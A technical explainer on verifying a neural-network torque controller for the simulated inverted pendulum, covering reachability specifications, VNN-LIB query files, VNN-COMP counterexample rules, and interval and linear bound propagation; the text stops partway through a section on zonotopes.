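# Verifying a neural-network controller for a pendulum: reachability specifications and clipped torque

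## What is being controlled, and what would it mean to verify the controller?

An inverted pendulum is a rod that pivots at one end and that a controller tries to keep upright. The rod can balance there, but any small lean grows unless something pushes it back, so the inverted pendulum has long been a test problem in control theory. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to balance it. Many times a second, the network reads the rod's angle and speed and outputs a torque (a turning force) for a motor to apply. Verifying the network means proving that the pendulum does what its designers require from every starting position in some range, including those nobody has tried. The proof has to cover the network, the physics of the rod and the limits of the motor, which can deliver only so much torque whatever the network outputs.

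### The pendulum and its motor

The pendulum's state at any moment consists of its angle θ and its angular velocity ω. The angle, in radians, is zero when the rod points straight up and π when it hangs straight down. The angular velocity is the rate of change of θ, in radians per second. Gravity changes ω by pulling the rod away from upright whenever it leans, and the motor changes ω by applying a torque u, in newton metres (N m). Control engineers call the physical system, here the rod with its equations of motion, the plant.

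A widely used version of the problem comes from Gymnasium, a free library of simulated control tasks that began as OpenAI's Gym. On the task's page, Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the torque lies between −2 and 2 N m and the angular velocity between −8 and 8 rad/s. The simulator moves forward in control steps of 0.05 seconds. If N(θ, ω) is the network's output and a prime marks the value one step later, then a single step is:

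u = clip(N(θ, ω), −2, 2)

ω′ = clip(ω + 0.05 (15 sin θ + 3u), −8, 8)

θ′ = θ + 0.05 ω′

Here clip(v, lower, upper) returns v if v lies between the two limits, and otherwise the nearer limit.

The 15 and the 3 come from the mechanics of a uniform rod. Moens's tutorial *Pendulum*, which rebuilds the task, gives the angular acceleration as (3g/2L) sin θ + 3u/(mL²), with gravity g = 10, mass m = 1 and length L = 1. Gravity acts at the rod's midpoint, exerting a torque of (mgL/2) sin θ, or 5 sin θ with these constants. Dividing the total torque, 5 sin θ + u, by the rod's moment of inertia, mL²/3 = 1/3, gives 15 sin θ + 3u.

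A verifier works on equations, and these have to match the code. Small variants of this task are in circulation, and although the differences matter little for training a controller, a proof about one variant does not automatically carry over to another. A copy of Gym's source file on a University of Leoben server has the constants and the order of operations given above: it clips the torque, updates the speed, clips the speed, and moves the angle with the clipped speed. But it also doubles the network's output before the first clip, so a network trained there reaches full torque at an output of 1. Moens's version wraps the new angle back into the range from −π to π after every step, whereas Gym's code wraps it only when computing the score. In the older v0 of the task, which ai-mrkogao's *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* reproduces, the angle moved with the unclipped speed. Gymnasium's version history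 describes the change to v1 as making "no difference in behavior", which is true only while the speed stays inside its limits. Gymnasium also passes the network cos θ, sin θ and ω instead of θ itself, in which case N(θ, ω) stands for the network with that conversion placed in front of it.

The clip on the torque represents the motor's limits, so if the network outputs −4, the motor applies −2. Engineers call it saturation when a clip returns one of its limits. The clip on the speed mainly keeps the simulated numbers within bounds and doesn't correspond to any part of the pendulum. With these constants, a rod that falls from rest at the top with the motor off reaches about 7.7 rad/s at the bottom, so the speed clip matters mostly in runs where the motor has driven the rod faster than gravity alone would. It may never act in a study of balancing near the top.

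The motor's maximum torque limits what any controller can achieve. To hold a leaning rod still, the motor must cancel gravity, and at full torque it can do so only while 15 sin θ ≤ 6, up to about 0.41 rad or 24°. If the rod is at rest at θ = 0.3 and the motor applies a torque of −2, the acceleration is 4.43 − 6 = −1.57, and the rod starts to return. At θ = 0.5 the same torque gives 7.19 − 6 = 1.19, and the rod falls further from upright. When the rod is horizontal, gravity exerts 5 N m against the motor's 2. notebook.community's *The pendulum environment* uses the word "under-actuated" for a pendulum like this one, whose motor cannot lift it directly from the bottom to the top. The controller has to swing the rod back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, and then catch it there. A rod beyond 0.41 rad that is already moving upwards fast enough can still reach the top without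 such a swing. Some requirements are therefore false for every possible network, such as the requirement that the controller take a rod at rest at 0.5 rad straight back to upright.

### What the network computes and where it comes from

The networks in most of this work are feed-forward ReLU networks. ReLU is the function max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, sets out the computation layer by layer. The network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies the activation function, here ReLU, to each entry of the result:

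next x = max(0, Wx + b)

The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer leaves out the ReLU. A very small controller with two ReLUs, or neurons, would be

N(θ, ω) = −max(0, 8θ + 2ω) + max(0, −8θ − 2ω)

For a rod at rest at 0.1 rad, the first neuron gives 0.8 and the second gives 0, so the torque is −0.8, which pushes the rod back towards upright. At 0.3 rad the output is −2.4 and the motor saturates. This toy network simplifies to −(8θ + 2ω), a standard linear controller, and it balances the rod if the rod starts close enough to the top. Networks of practical size do not simplify in this way. JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* uses a controller with two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, or about 750 weights and constants, for the pendulum in the yearly verification competition, which is a different model with other constants. Such a network is still piecewise linear, because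 each neuron either passes its input through or returns zero, and the output is linear in θ and ω as long as no neuron switches. But it can have a great many pieces, and nobody can tell how the pendulum will behave by reading the weights.

Training sets the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, the network starts with random weights and repeatedly controls the simulated pendulum from random starting states, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise a score. Gymnasium's score for one step is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), which is zero when the rod stands upright and still without any torque, and about −16.3 at worst. A run lasts 200 steps, or ten simulated seconds. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, mention another method, in which the network learns to imitate an existing controller that chooses its actions by solving an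 optimisation problem. Both methods tend to improve the network's behaviour on the cases it meets in training. If a controller drops the rod from only one start in ten thousand, fixing that fault would barely raise its average score, so training may not remove it.

### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the trained controller from many starting states gives useful evidence, which may be enough for a toy or a laboratory demonstration. If 10,000 runs from random starts all succeed, a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of runs, puts the share of failing starts below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this bound applies to starts drawn at random, and the failing ones may be clustered at an edge of the range, where a sensor error or an unlucky push could repeatedly put the system. In JuliaReach's example, the corner of the starting region with the largest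 angle and speed violates the requirement, while a slightly smaller region passes. In Everett's terms, samples under-approximate the reachable set, the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, because they omit the states that no sample happened to reach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot supply.

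A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a property holds for every input in a region or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f(x) = x and the claim is that the output is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is enough to refute this claim. Proving a true claim is harder because the verifier must account for infinitely many inputs.

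Most verifiers do this by over-approximation, computing a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach but may also contain others. Suppose the rod must stay within 0.4 rad of upright, and it never actually leans more than 0.35. A computed bound of 0.38 proves that the requirement holds, but a bound of 0.42 leaves it unproved, because the excess may come from the approximation rather than the pendulum's motion. The tool that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, therefore has three possible verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown.

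A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Papers define these terms slightly differently. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), soundness concerns only the verdict "holds", and a solver that reports a violation where there is none is incomplete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, requiring counterexamples to be genuine as well. Under the survey's definition, a tool described as "sound but incomplete" may raise false alarms, but any property it proves does hold, which is what matters for safety.

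Even then, the guarantee applies only to a mathematical model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the difference between that model and the deployed network, whose arithmetic rounds. A proof that is correct for exact real numbers may fail for the program that runs on the motor's computer. A real motor and rod also follow the pendulum equations only approximately.

### The network alone and the network in the loop

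Verifying a controller can mean answering either of two different questions. The simpler one, the open-loop question, is whether the network alone maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y. Fink and colleagues call such properties static because they do not involve time. For the pendulum, one might require the torque to be negative whenever θ is between 0.1 and 0.2 and ω is between −0.1 and 0.1, so that the motor pushes the leaning rod back. The toy network above satisfies this requirement because its output never exceeds −0.6 for those inputs.

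The other question is about the closed loop, in which the torque changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Li and colleagues write each step of this loop as a single map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f is the plant. Running the system means applying g repeatedly. A closed-loop property might require the rod to stay within 0.4 rad of upright for 20 steps, or one second, in every run that starts with θ between −0.2 and 0.2 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1.

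A correct open-loop proof does not guarantee that the pendulum will stay upright. The weaker controller N(θ, ω) = −4θ, which two ReLU neurons can also represent, passes the static test just given because it pushes towards upright at every angle. But near the top, gravity exerts a torque of about 5θ, which is more than the controller's opposing 4θ, so a rod at rest with the slightest lean falls over. Examining the network alone cannot reveal this fault, because it depends on how the network's torque compares with gravity's.

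Something similar happened with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Neural networks that compress an early prototype of the system became one of the most popular benchmarks for network verifiers. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports an attempt to prove that the closed loop, which includes the aircraft's motion, is safe. The attempt found many situations that end in near mid-air collisions, even assuming perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvring. Some involved more extreme velocities than random simulation had found.

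The closed loop is also harder to verify. Everett points out that any looseness in the bound on the network's output widens the set of possible inputs at the next step, so the errors compound. The verifier must also handle the plant, which for the pendulum adds a sine and two clips at every step. Fink and colleagues note that methods for static properties do not in general carry over to feedback loops, although one can sometimes restate a property over time as a static one.

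This is why researchers keep returning to a system with only two state variables. Its states form a plane, so one can draw the starting region, the computed bounds and a few hundred simulated runs in the same picture and see whether a claimed proof is plausible. The plane is also easy to divide into boxes. A verifier that splits each variable's range into 100 parts has 10,000 boxes to examine for the pendulum, but a trillion for a system with six variables. Everett lists high-dimensional plants among the open problems, and success on the pendulum is weak evidence about them. The pendulum can still be difficult to verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes it among the test systems for a method that learns Lyapunov functions, which are functions of the state that decrease along every run and so prove that the system settles. The paper's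 verification procedure succeeded on the pendulum in every trial, while dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear constraints, exceeded a one-hour limit in two of four trials.

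## How is a safety requirement written as a condition on regions of states?

Verifiers work with requirements of one basic form: whenever the input of a function lies in one region, its output must lie in another. For a function f, an input region X and an output region Y, the requirement is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

If f is the controller alone, the condition on f(x) restricts the torque. If f is one step of the closed loop, it restricts where the pendulum can go next. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) calls the condition on x the pre-condition and the condition on f(x) the post-condition. In its example, a network acts as a car's cruise control. When the car's speed is between 0 and 50, another car's speed relative to it is between −50 and 50, and the distance between them is between 0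 and 150, the network must output an acceleration between −3 and 1.

One pair of regions is often not enough. Suppose a designer wants the motor to push left when the rod leans right, and right when the rod leans left. Putting both leans into X and both directions of torque into Y would also admit a controller that always pushes the wrong way. The designer needs a list of pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₘ, Yₘ) and the requirement that

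for every i and every x in Xᵢ, f(x) is in Yᵢ.

A verifier can check the pairs one at a time. Lists of such pairs appear in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers that is separate from the one JuliaReach's pendulum comes from. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark NN4Sys, which includes two networks that replace a database index. Their specifications are lists of input intervals, each paired with the interval in which the network's output must lie.

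### Why boxes and polyhedra

The regions are usually boxes or polyhedra. A box gives each variable a lower and an upper limit, so for the pendulum it is a rectangle in the plane of θ and ω. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. For example, the states in which the toy controller −(8θ + 2ω) does not saturate the motor form the strip −2 ≤ 8θ + 2ω ≤ 2.

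Boxes and polyhedra make the arithmetic easy. On the box with θ in [0.1, 0.2] and ω in [−0.1, 0.1], the largest value of 8θ + 2ω is 1.8, reached with both variables at their upper limits because both coefficients are positive. On a polyhedron, linear programming finds the largest value. These shapes also suit ReLU networks, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, write exactly as a list of polyhedra with one linear function for each. Cutting one of those polyhedra with another linear inequality leaves a polyhedron, so the method never has to handle a curved boundary.

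A box can replace a curved region if this makes the requirement stricter, so a starting region has to grow and a goal region has to shrink. For example, the disc θ² + ω² ≤ 0.01 becomes a square with θ and ω between −0.1 and 0.1 if it is the starting region, or between −0.07 and 0.07 if it is the goal. The other option is to compute the function that defines the curved region and set limits on its value. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for a flying robot, uses ring-shaped regions c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a trained Lyapunov function.

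### Requirements over many steps

Most of what a designer wants from a pendulum controller concerns a whole run. Let x₀ be the starting state and xₖ the state after k control steps, so that each state follows from the one before by the closed-loop map g. A requirement to avoid an unsafe region U for N steps is then

for every x₀ in X and every k from 0 to N, xₖ is not in U.

Sotoudeh and Thakur require that, from any valid start, the pendulum's rod not dip below the horizontal during the first K steps. Here U is the set of states with |θ| > π/2. Checking a requirement up to a fixed number of steps is called bounded model checking.

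Avoiding a fall is not the same as balancing, so a designer may also name a goal region G, such as |θ| ≤ 0.05 and |ω| ≤ 0.1, and require the pendulum to be there at step N:

for every x₀ in X, x_N is in G.

Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a looser version, in which each run may arrive at its own time:

for every x₀ in X there is a k from 0 to N such that xₖ is in G.

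The order of the quantifiers matters. "There is a k such that for every x₀" would require all runs to be in the goal region at the same moment, which is much harder to achieve from a large starting region. A weakness of the looser version, "for every x₀ there is a k", is that a rod that passes slowly through upright and falls over on the other side satisfies it.

A reach-avoid requirement combines a goal region G with an unsafe region U. In some versions, a run has to avoid U only until it reaches G. Akinwande and colleagues require it to avoid U at every step up to the time limit, including steps after it reaches G. This suits a pendulum better because the rod can fall after reaching the top. Their running example is a car that must drive from a small box of positions, headings and speeds into a goal box within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds each. The model adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001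 to the speed equation at every step, so the requirement must hold for every combination of starting state and error sequence.

Akinwande and colleagues also let the unsafe region change from step to step, and this makes it possible to write requirements about a time window. To keep the pendulum in a band B from step a to step b, the designer requires that

for every x₀ in X and every k from a to b, xₖ is in B.

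A state is unsafe if it lies outside B between steps a and b, and safe otherwise. The pendulum in the yearly closed-loop competition has a requirement of this kind. When the rod starts at the bottom, the requirement has to be limited to a time window, because no controller can have the rod upright at step 0.

### Turning many steps into one query

All these requirements have a fixed number of steps, so unrolling the loop reduces them to the basic form. Unrolling means copying the controller and the plant once per control step and connecting each copy's output to the next copy's input. This gives a single function F that takes x₀ and returns the list x₁, x₂, …, x_N. For the requirement that the rod stay within 0.4 rad of upright for 20 steps, F has 2 inputs and 40 outputs, and Y is the region in which all 20 angles lie between −0.4 and 0.4. The requirement is again that F(x₀) is in Y for every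 x₀ in X.

Unrolling introduces no approximation, but it makes the function large. The function for 20 steps of the Gymnasium pendulum contains 20 copies of the network, 20 sines and 40 clips.

The VNN-COMP format also suits some requirements better than others, because a specification lists violations as alternatives, each a set of inequalities that hold together. A run violates the 20-step requirement if any one angle is too large or too small, which gives 40 alternatives. A run violates the looser goal requirement if it misses G at every step from 0 to 20, and a state can miss G in four ways, since its angle or its speed can be too low or too high. Listing the violations of the goal requirement therefore takes 4²¹ alternatives, more than four trillion. Extending F to compute a single number avoids this list. At each step, the extended F takes the largest of the four amounts by which the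 state exceeds the limits of G, and then it takes the smallest of these results over all the steps. The run reaches the goal exactly when this number is at most zero. ReLUs are enough to build this extension, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

### One requirement written in full

Take a rod that leans between 0.1 and 0.2 rad to one side and moves at no more than 0.1 rad/s in either direction. After one control step, it should be moving back towards upright. Because θ is positive, this means that the new angular velocity ω′ must be negative:

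for all θ and ω, if 0.1 ≤ θ ≤ 0.2 and −0.1 ≤ ω ≤ 0.1, then ω′ < 0,

where ω′ = clip(ω + 0.05 (15 sin θ + 3 clip(N(θ, ω), −2, 2)), −8, 8).

A counterexample is then a pair of numbers θ and ω that satisfies

0.1 ≤ θ ≤ 0.2 and −0.1 ≤ ω ≤ 0.1 and ω′ ≥ 0.

To pass this to a tool, the author prepares two files. One is in ONNX, an open format that stores a network as a graph of operations, and here it contains the whole formula for ω′, with the controller inside it. The other is in VNN-LIB, the standard format for the conditions on inputs and outputs. In the current version of VNN-LIB, after a line that gives the version number, the file reads:

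```
(declare-network step
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.0))
```

X[0] is θ, X[1] is ω and Y[0] is ω′. The operator comes before the two things it compares, so the first assertion means X[0] ≥ 0.1. All five assertions must hold at once.

The last assertion negates the requirement because the file describes a counterexample. If the tool returns "satisfiable", it has found a start from which the rod is not moving back, such as θ = 0.1, ω = 0.1 for the toy controller −(8θ + 2ω). If a sound tool returns "unsatisfiable", no such start exists in the box, and the requirement is proved. SobolBox, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, however, returns "unsatisfiable" when bounds that it estimates from samples exclude a violation. Its developer describes these answers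 as high-confidence but unsound.

Writing the desired condition, ω′ < 0, in the last line gives a misleading result. A controller that always pushes the wrong way hard enough would produce "unsatisfiable", which looks like a proof. The mistake is easy to make because Demarchi and colleagues list the safe range of accelerations among the constraints of their cruise-control example, whereas under the competition's rules, the constraints define a counterexample.

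### What the file format can and cannot express

VNN-COMP has used VNN-LIB since the competition's second edition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of version 1.0. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It did not formally define what a query meant, and it could not specify whether numbers were exact or rounded. It also allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array, whereas a closed loop applies the same controller at every step.

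*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) places version 1.0 within the linear, quantifier-free part of SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. A linear language has no sine, so the specification could not include the pendulum's equations. Without quantifiers, a query can only check whether some input satisfies all the assertions. No single query can express whether every starting state in a box has some torque that would keep the rod from falling, because that requires "for every" followed by "there is".

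Benchmark authors got round these limits by moving parts of the specification into the network file. Ladner and colleagues reproduce several authors' explanations:

- In ml4acopf, a benchmark about electric power grids, a second part of the network uses sines and cosines to compute how far the first part's answer breaks the physical constraints. The authors put it there because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions.
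- LinearizeNN compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear formula, so the permitted output depends on the input. Its authors added a connection that copies the inputs into the output.
- The files in cersyve, a set of control tasks, already combine the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety constraints, so a verifier can treat each file as one ordinary network.

The one-step pendulum file uses the same method and doesn't need LinearizeNN's copied inputs. The rod leans less after the step if θ′ < θ, which compares an output with an input. Since θ′ = θ + 0.05 ω′, this condition is equivalent to ω′ < 0, which involves only an output.

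Moving the plant into the network file has drawbacks. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is no longer the one that runs in the deployed system, and that a solver given a merged file cannot reuse results about one copy of a network for the other copies. Whoever writes the file may also change the plant to suit the tools. The flying-robot benchmark with ring-shaped regions replaces the equations for the robot's dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which removes the trigonometric functions. A proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to bound how far it is from the real equations.

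Version 2.0 removes some of these limits. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and VNN-COMP first used it in 2026. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. For the pendulum, a query could keep the controller and the plant in separate ONNX files and add equalities that set the plant's torque to the controller's output. The controller's file can then be the one that runs on the motor's computer. A second control step would declare both networks again, using the keyword "equal-to" to mark them as the same networks as before. Roy and colleagues argue that this makes solving far more efficient, because the solver can reuse bounds between copies.

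Queries can also refer to values inside a network. In the merged one-step file, the author could name the controller's output before the clip and ask for a counterexample in which the motor is not saturated. This would separate failures caused by the controller from those caused by the motor's limit. The type "real" in the query above, another addition, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so the result may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the running program.

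The assertions still allow only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the pendulum's sine has to stay in an ONNX file, either merged with the controller or separate. Sources disagree about how much of the arithmetic is new. Roy and colleagues say the operations are the same as in version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list linear constraints among the features version 1.0 lacked. There was no formal grammar to settle the question, so the answer probably depended on the tool.

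All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and used version 1.0 for the rest. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, 2024) translates specifications from a richer language with quantifiers into a tree of VNN-LIB queries, so people need not write the queries by hand.

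### When a counterexample counts

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the output may differ slightly from the verifier's because the two programs may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the organisers ignored the outputs that tools supplied and recomputed them from the inputs with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. Until then, the competition had also accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small fixed tolerance.

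With the tolerance, two tools could give opposite verdicts and both be right. If the largest possible ω′ over the whole box in the one-step example is −0.00005, the requirement holds, and a tool that proves it is right. But if the check accepts ω′ ≥ −0.0001 as a violation, another tool can submit a "counterexample" that passes the check. A tolerance on the inputs has a similar effect because it admits starts slightly outside the box, such as θ = 0.20005. These conflicts mattered for scoring because a correct verdict earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

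Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, and if the output also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that found it still receives full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds and cases very close to the limit can still change class.

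A result this close to the limit should concern a pendulum controller's designer, whichever class it falls into. Requiring ω′ ≤ −0.01 instead of ω′ < 0 would keep rounding errors of this size from determining whether the rod is moving back.

### Errors in the specification

A verifier cannot check whether the specification expresses what the designer wanted. For example, the starting region may be too small to be useful. The box in the one-step example covers about 0.02 per cent of the pendulum's possible states, taking angles from −π to π and speeds from −8 to 8 rad/s. A proof for this box does not cover the second control step, because a rod that starts at 0.1 rad and moves towards upright leaves the box at once. To cover a longer run, the designer needs either an unrolled requirement or a list of pairs in which each output region fits inside the next input region.

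A requirement that covers a fixed number of steps can miss a later failure. The controller N(θ, ω) = −4θ is too weak to hold the rod against gravity, yet it satisfies the requirement that a rod released at rest within 0.1 rad of upright stay within 0.4 rad for 20 steps. Released from 0.1 rad, the rod leans about 0.30 rad at step 20 and passes 0.4 rad at step 24. A requirement checked only at each step can also miss a violation between steps. At 8 rad/s, the rod turns 0.4 rad in one control step, so a real rod could cross a narrow forbidden range of angles without being inside it at any step.

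Other requirements can be met without good control. Every network keeps the Gymnasium pendulum's speed within 8 rad/s, because the simulator clips the speed to that range. A controller that always outputs zero satisfies the requirement that a rod starting at rest, hanging down, never exceeds 1 rad/s. Also requiring the rod to reach a goal region rules out this controller, unless the goal region contains the starting region and being there at step 0 counts as reaching it.

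A typing error can also produce a proof. Swapping the limits in the one-step file, so that θ must be at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, leaves no input that satisfies the assertions, and the correct answer is then "unsatisfiable" for every controller. Two quick tests catch many such errors. The query should be satisfiable without its last assertion, and the full query should produce a counterexample when the controller pushes the wrong way.

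These tests would not catch a plausible but wrong number. In the cruise-control example, the formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives −1 to 3. A verifier would check whichever range is in the file.

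## How does a verifier work out where the closed loop can go?

The commonest method is set propagation, in which the verifier follows the whole starting region through the loop at once instead of following single runs. Each control step takes one cycle:

1. Enclose all the current states in a set of simple shape, such as a box.
2. Push this set through the network and the clip to get bounds on the torque.
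3. Push the states and torques through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare the new set with the specification, and begin the next cycle from it.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that the computed sets contain every reachable state. The first set is the starting region. If the set at step k contains every state reachable at that step, so does the set at step k + 1, because the cycle may add unreachable states but never drops a reachable one. If none of the computed sets touches the unsafe region, no run can enter it. If one does, the result is inconclusive.

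The cycle runs for a fixed number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves that without such a limit, no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU controller, whether the loop ever reaches a given region. This holds even for a plant that only copies the controller's output into the state, because a ReLU network can carry out one instruction of a simple computer at each step, so the loop can run a whole program. If the number of steps is fixed and the plant is piecewise linear, an exact answer is possible in principle, because the network and the plant each turn a polyhedron into a finite number of polyhedra. But the number of polyhedra can grow at every step, and the sine in the pendulum's dynamics makes them curved, so practical verifiers over-approximate the reachable set.

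### One step with intervals

The simplest enclosure is an interval for each variable. Take the one-step requirement again: if θ lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1, then ω′ must be negative. Let the controller be N(θ, ω) = −20θ − 4ω, which pushes harder than the earlier toy network. Interval arithmetic works through the formula one operation at a time and records only the smallest and largest value of each result:

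- N lies between −20(0.2) − 4(0.1) = −4.4 and −20(0.1) − 4(−0.1) = −1.6.
- The clipped torque u lies between −2 and −1.6.
- The gravity term 15 sin θ lies between 1.50 and 2.98.
- ω′ lies between −0.1 + 0.05 (1.50 − 6) = −0.325 and 0.1 + 0.05 (2.98 − 4.8) = 0.009.

The upper limit is positive, so this calculation does not prove the requirement. The requirement does hold, however, because the true range of ω′ is about −0.310 to −0.051.

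The value 0.009 comes from combining the speed and gravity of a rod at θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 with a motor torque of only −1.6, and these never occur together. The controller outputs −1.6 at the opposite corner of the box, where θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.1. At θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 it outputs −4.4, and the motor applies its full −2. Once the torque is represented only as an interval, the calculation leaves out the fact that a larger lean brings a stronger push. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, criticise earlier methods for the same fault, because they apply both extremes of control at every state, which no controller does outside contrived examples.

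### Two ways to repair the bound

One remedy is to split the box, because a smaller box leaves less room for impossible combinations. If θ runs from 0.1 to 0.15, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of −0.028 for ω′. If θ runs from 0.15 to 0.2, the motor is saturated throughout and the upper limit is −0.051. Both limits are negative, so one split is enough to prove the requirement. Splitting the range of ω at zero also works.

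The other remedy keeps the box whole and bounds the torque by a formula in θ and ω instead of by a number. For N between −4.4 and −1.6, the clipped torque never exceeds the straight line −1.371 + N/7. Substituting N = −20θ − 4ω, and using sin θ ≤ θ for positive angles, gives

ω′ ≤ 0.914ω + 0.321θ − 0.206.

On the box, the right-hand side is largest at θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, where it is about −0.050. This bound proves the requirement without splitting the box and is within 0.001 of the true maximum. The negative effect of θ on the torque partly cancels its positive effect on gravity, which could not happen when torque and gravity were separate intervals.

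For a real network, the verifier has to derive such a formula through many neurons. CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output. If a ReLU's input v is known to lie between −p and q, with p and q positive, then its output max(0, v) lies below the line q(v + p)/(p + q) and above αv for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN replaces each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. Li and colleagues apply this to a graph of elementary operations that contains both controller and plant. They bound the sine in the same way, with tangents and chords, so the final bound on ω′ is a linear formula in the starting state.

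Everett and colleagues show that the two remedies work well together. They use linear bounds on the controller to turn each limit on the next state into a linear program, which is quick to solve. Without splitting, their sets are looser than those of an older method based on semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation. With splitting, the paper reports a tenth of the excess in half the computing time. Their plants are linear, so these figures do not include the computation needed to bound a sine.

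### How the errors grow

An excess of 0.06 rad/s in one step may look harmless, but such errors compound in a loop. To see how fast, let the pendulum start within 0.01 rad of upright, at no more than 0.01 rad/s, under the same controller −20θ − 4ω. The motor does not saturate in any actual run from these starts, and the rod settles. After four steps, the limits on either side of zero are:

| Method | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) |
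|---|---|---|
| Actual reachable set | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Box after every step, controller and plant bounded together | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Box after every step, torque bounded separately | 0.063 | 0.58 |

When the verifier bounds the torque separately, the box roughly doubles at every step. After four steps, the controller's possible output on that box covers the motor's full torque range, so from then on the calculation allows any torque at any angle. By step 9 the box extends past 0.4 rad, so a verifier using this method could not prove that the rod stays up for half a second.

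*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives a similar example in continuous time. The plant is stable by itself and the controller makes it more stable, but bounding the two separately fails to show that the loop is stable. Substituting the controller into the plant's equations before computing the bounds removes the problem. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) makes the substitution possible for neural networks by using CROWN's linear bounds in place of fixed limits on the control input.

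A smaller loss remains even then, as the middle row of the table shows. The reachable set after one step is a slanted parallelogram, because rods that lean right are now moving left. Drawing an upright box around it adds corners that no run reaches, and the next step carries these corners forward, which is called the wrapping effect. In this example the box still shrinks, but eventually by only 3 per cent a step, whereas the actual set shrinks by 24 per cent.

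Splitting the starting region helps little when the bounds double in width at each step. Halving both sides of the starting box produces four boxes and delays the growth by about one step, so delaying it by twenty steps would take around 4²⁰ boxes, or a trillion. Splitting is far more effective once the bounds keep the link between torque and state, because each cut then also makes the linear bounds fit better. However, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) calls efficient partitioning for closed loops an open problem.

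### Shapes that store more than a box

A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect for linear motion. It is the set of all points c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each factor aᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. The starting box in the table is θ = 0.01a and ω = 0.01b. After one step, treating sin θ as θ, the states are

θ′ = 0.0089a + 0.0002b, ω′ = −0.0225a + 0.0040b.

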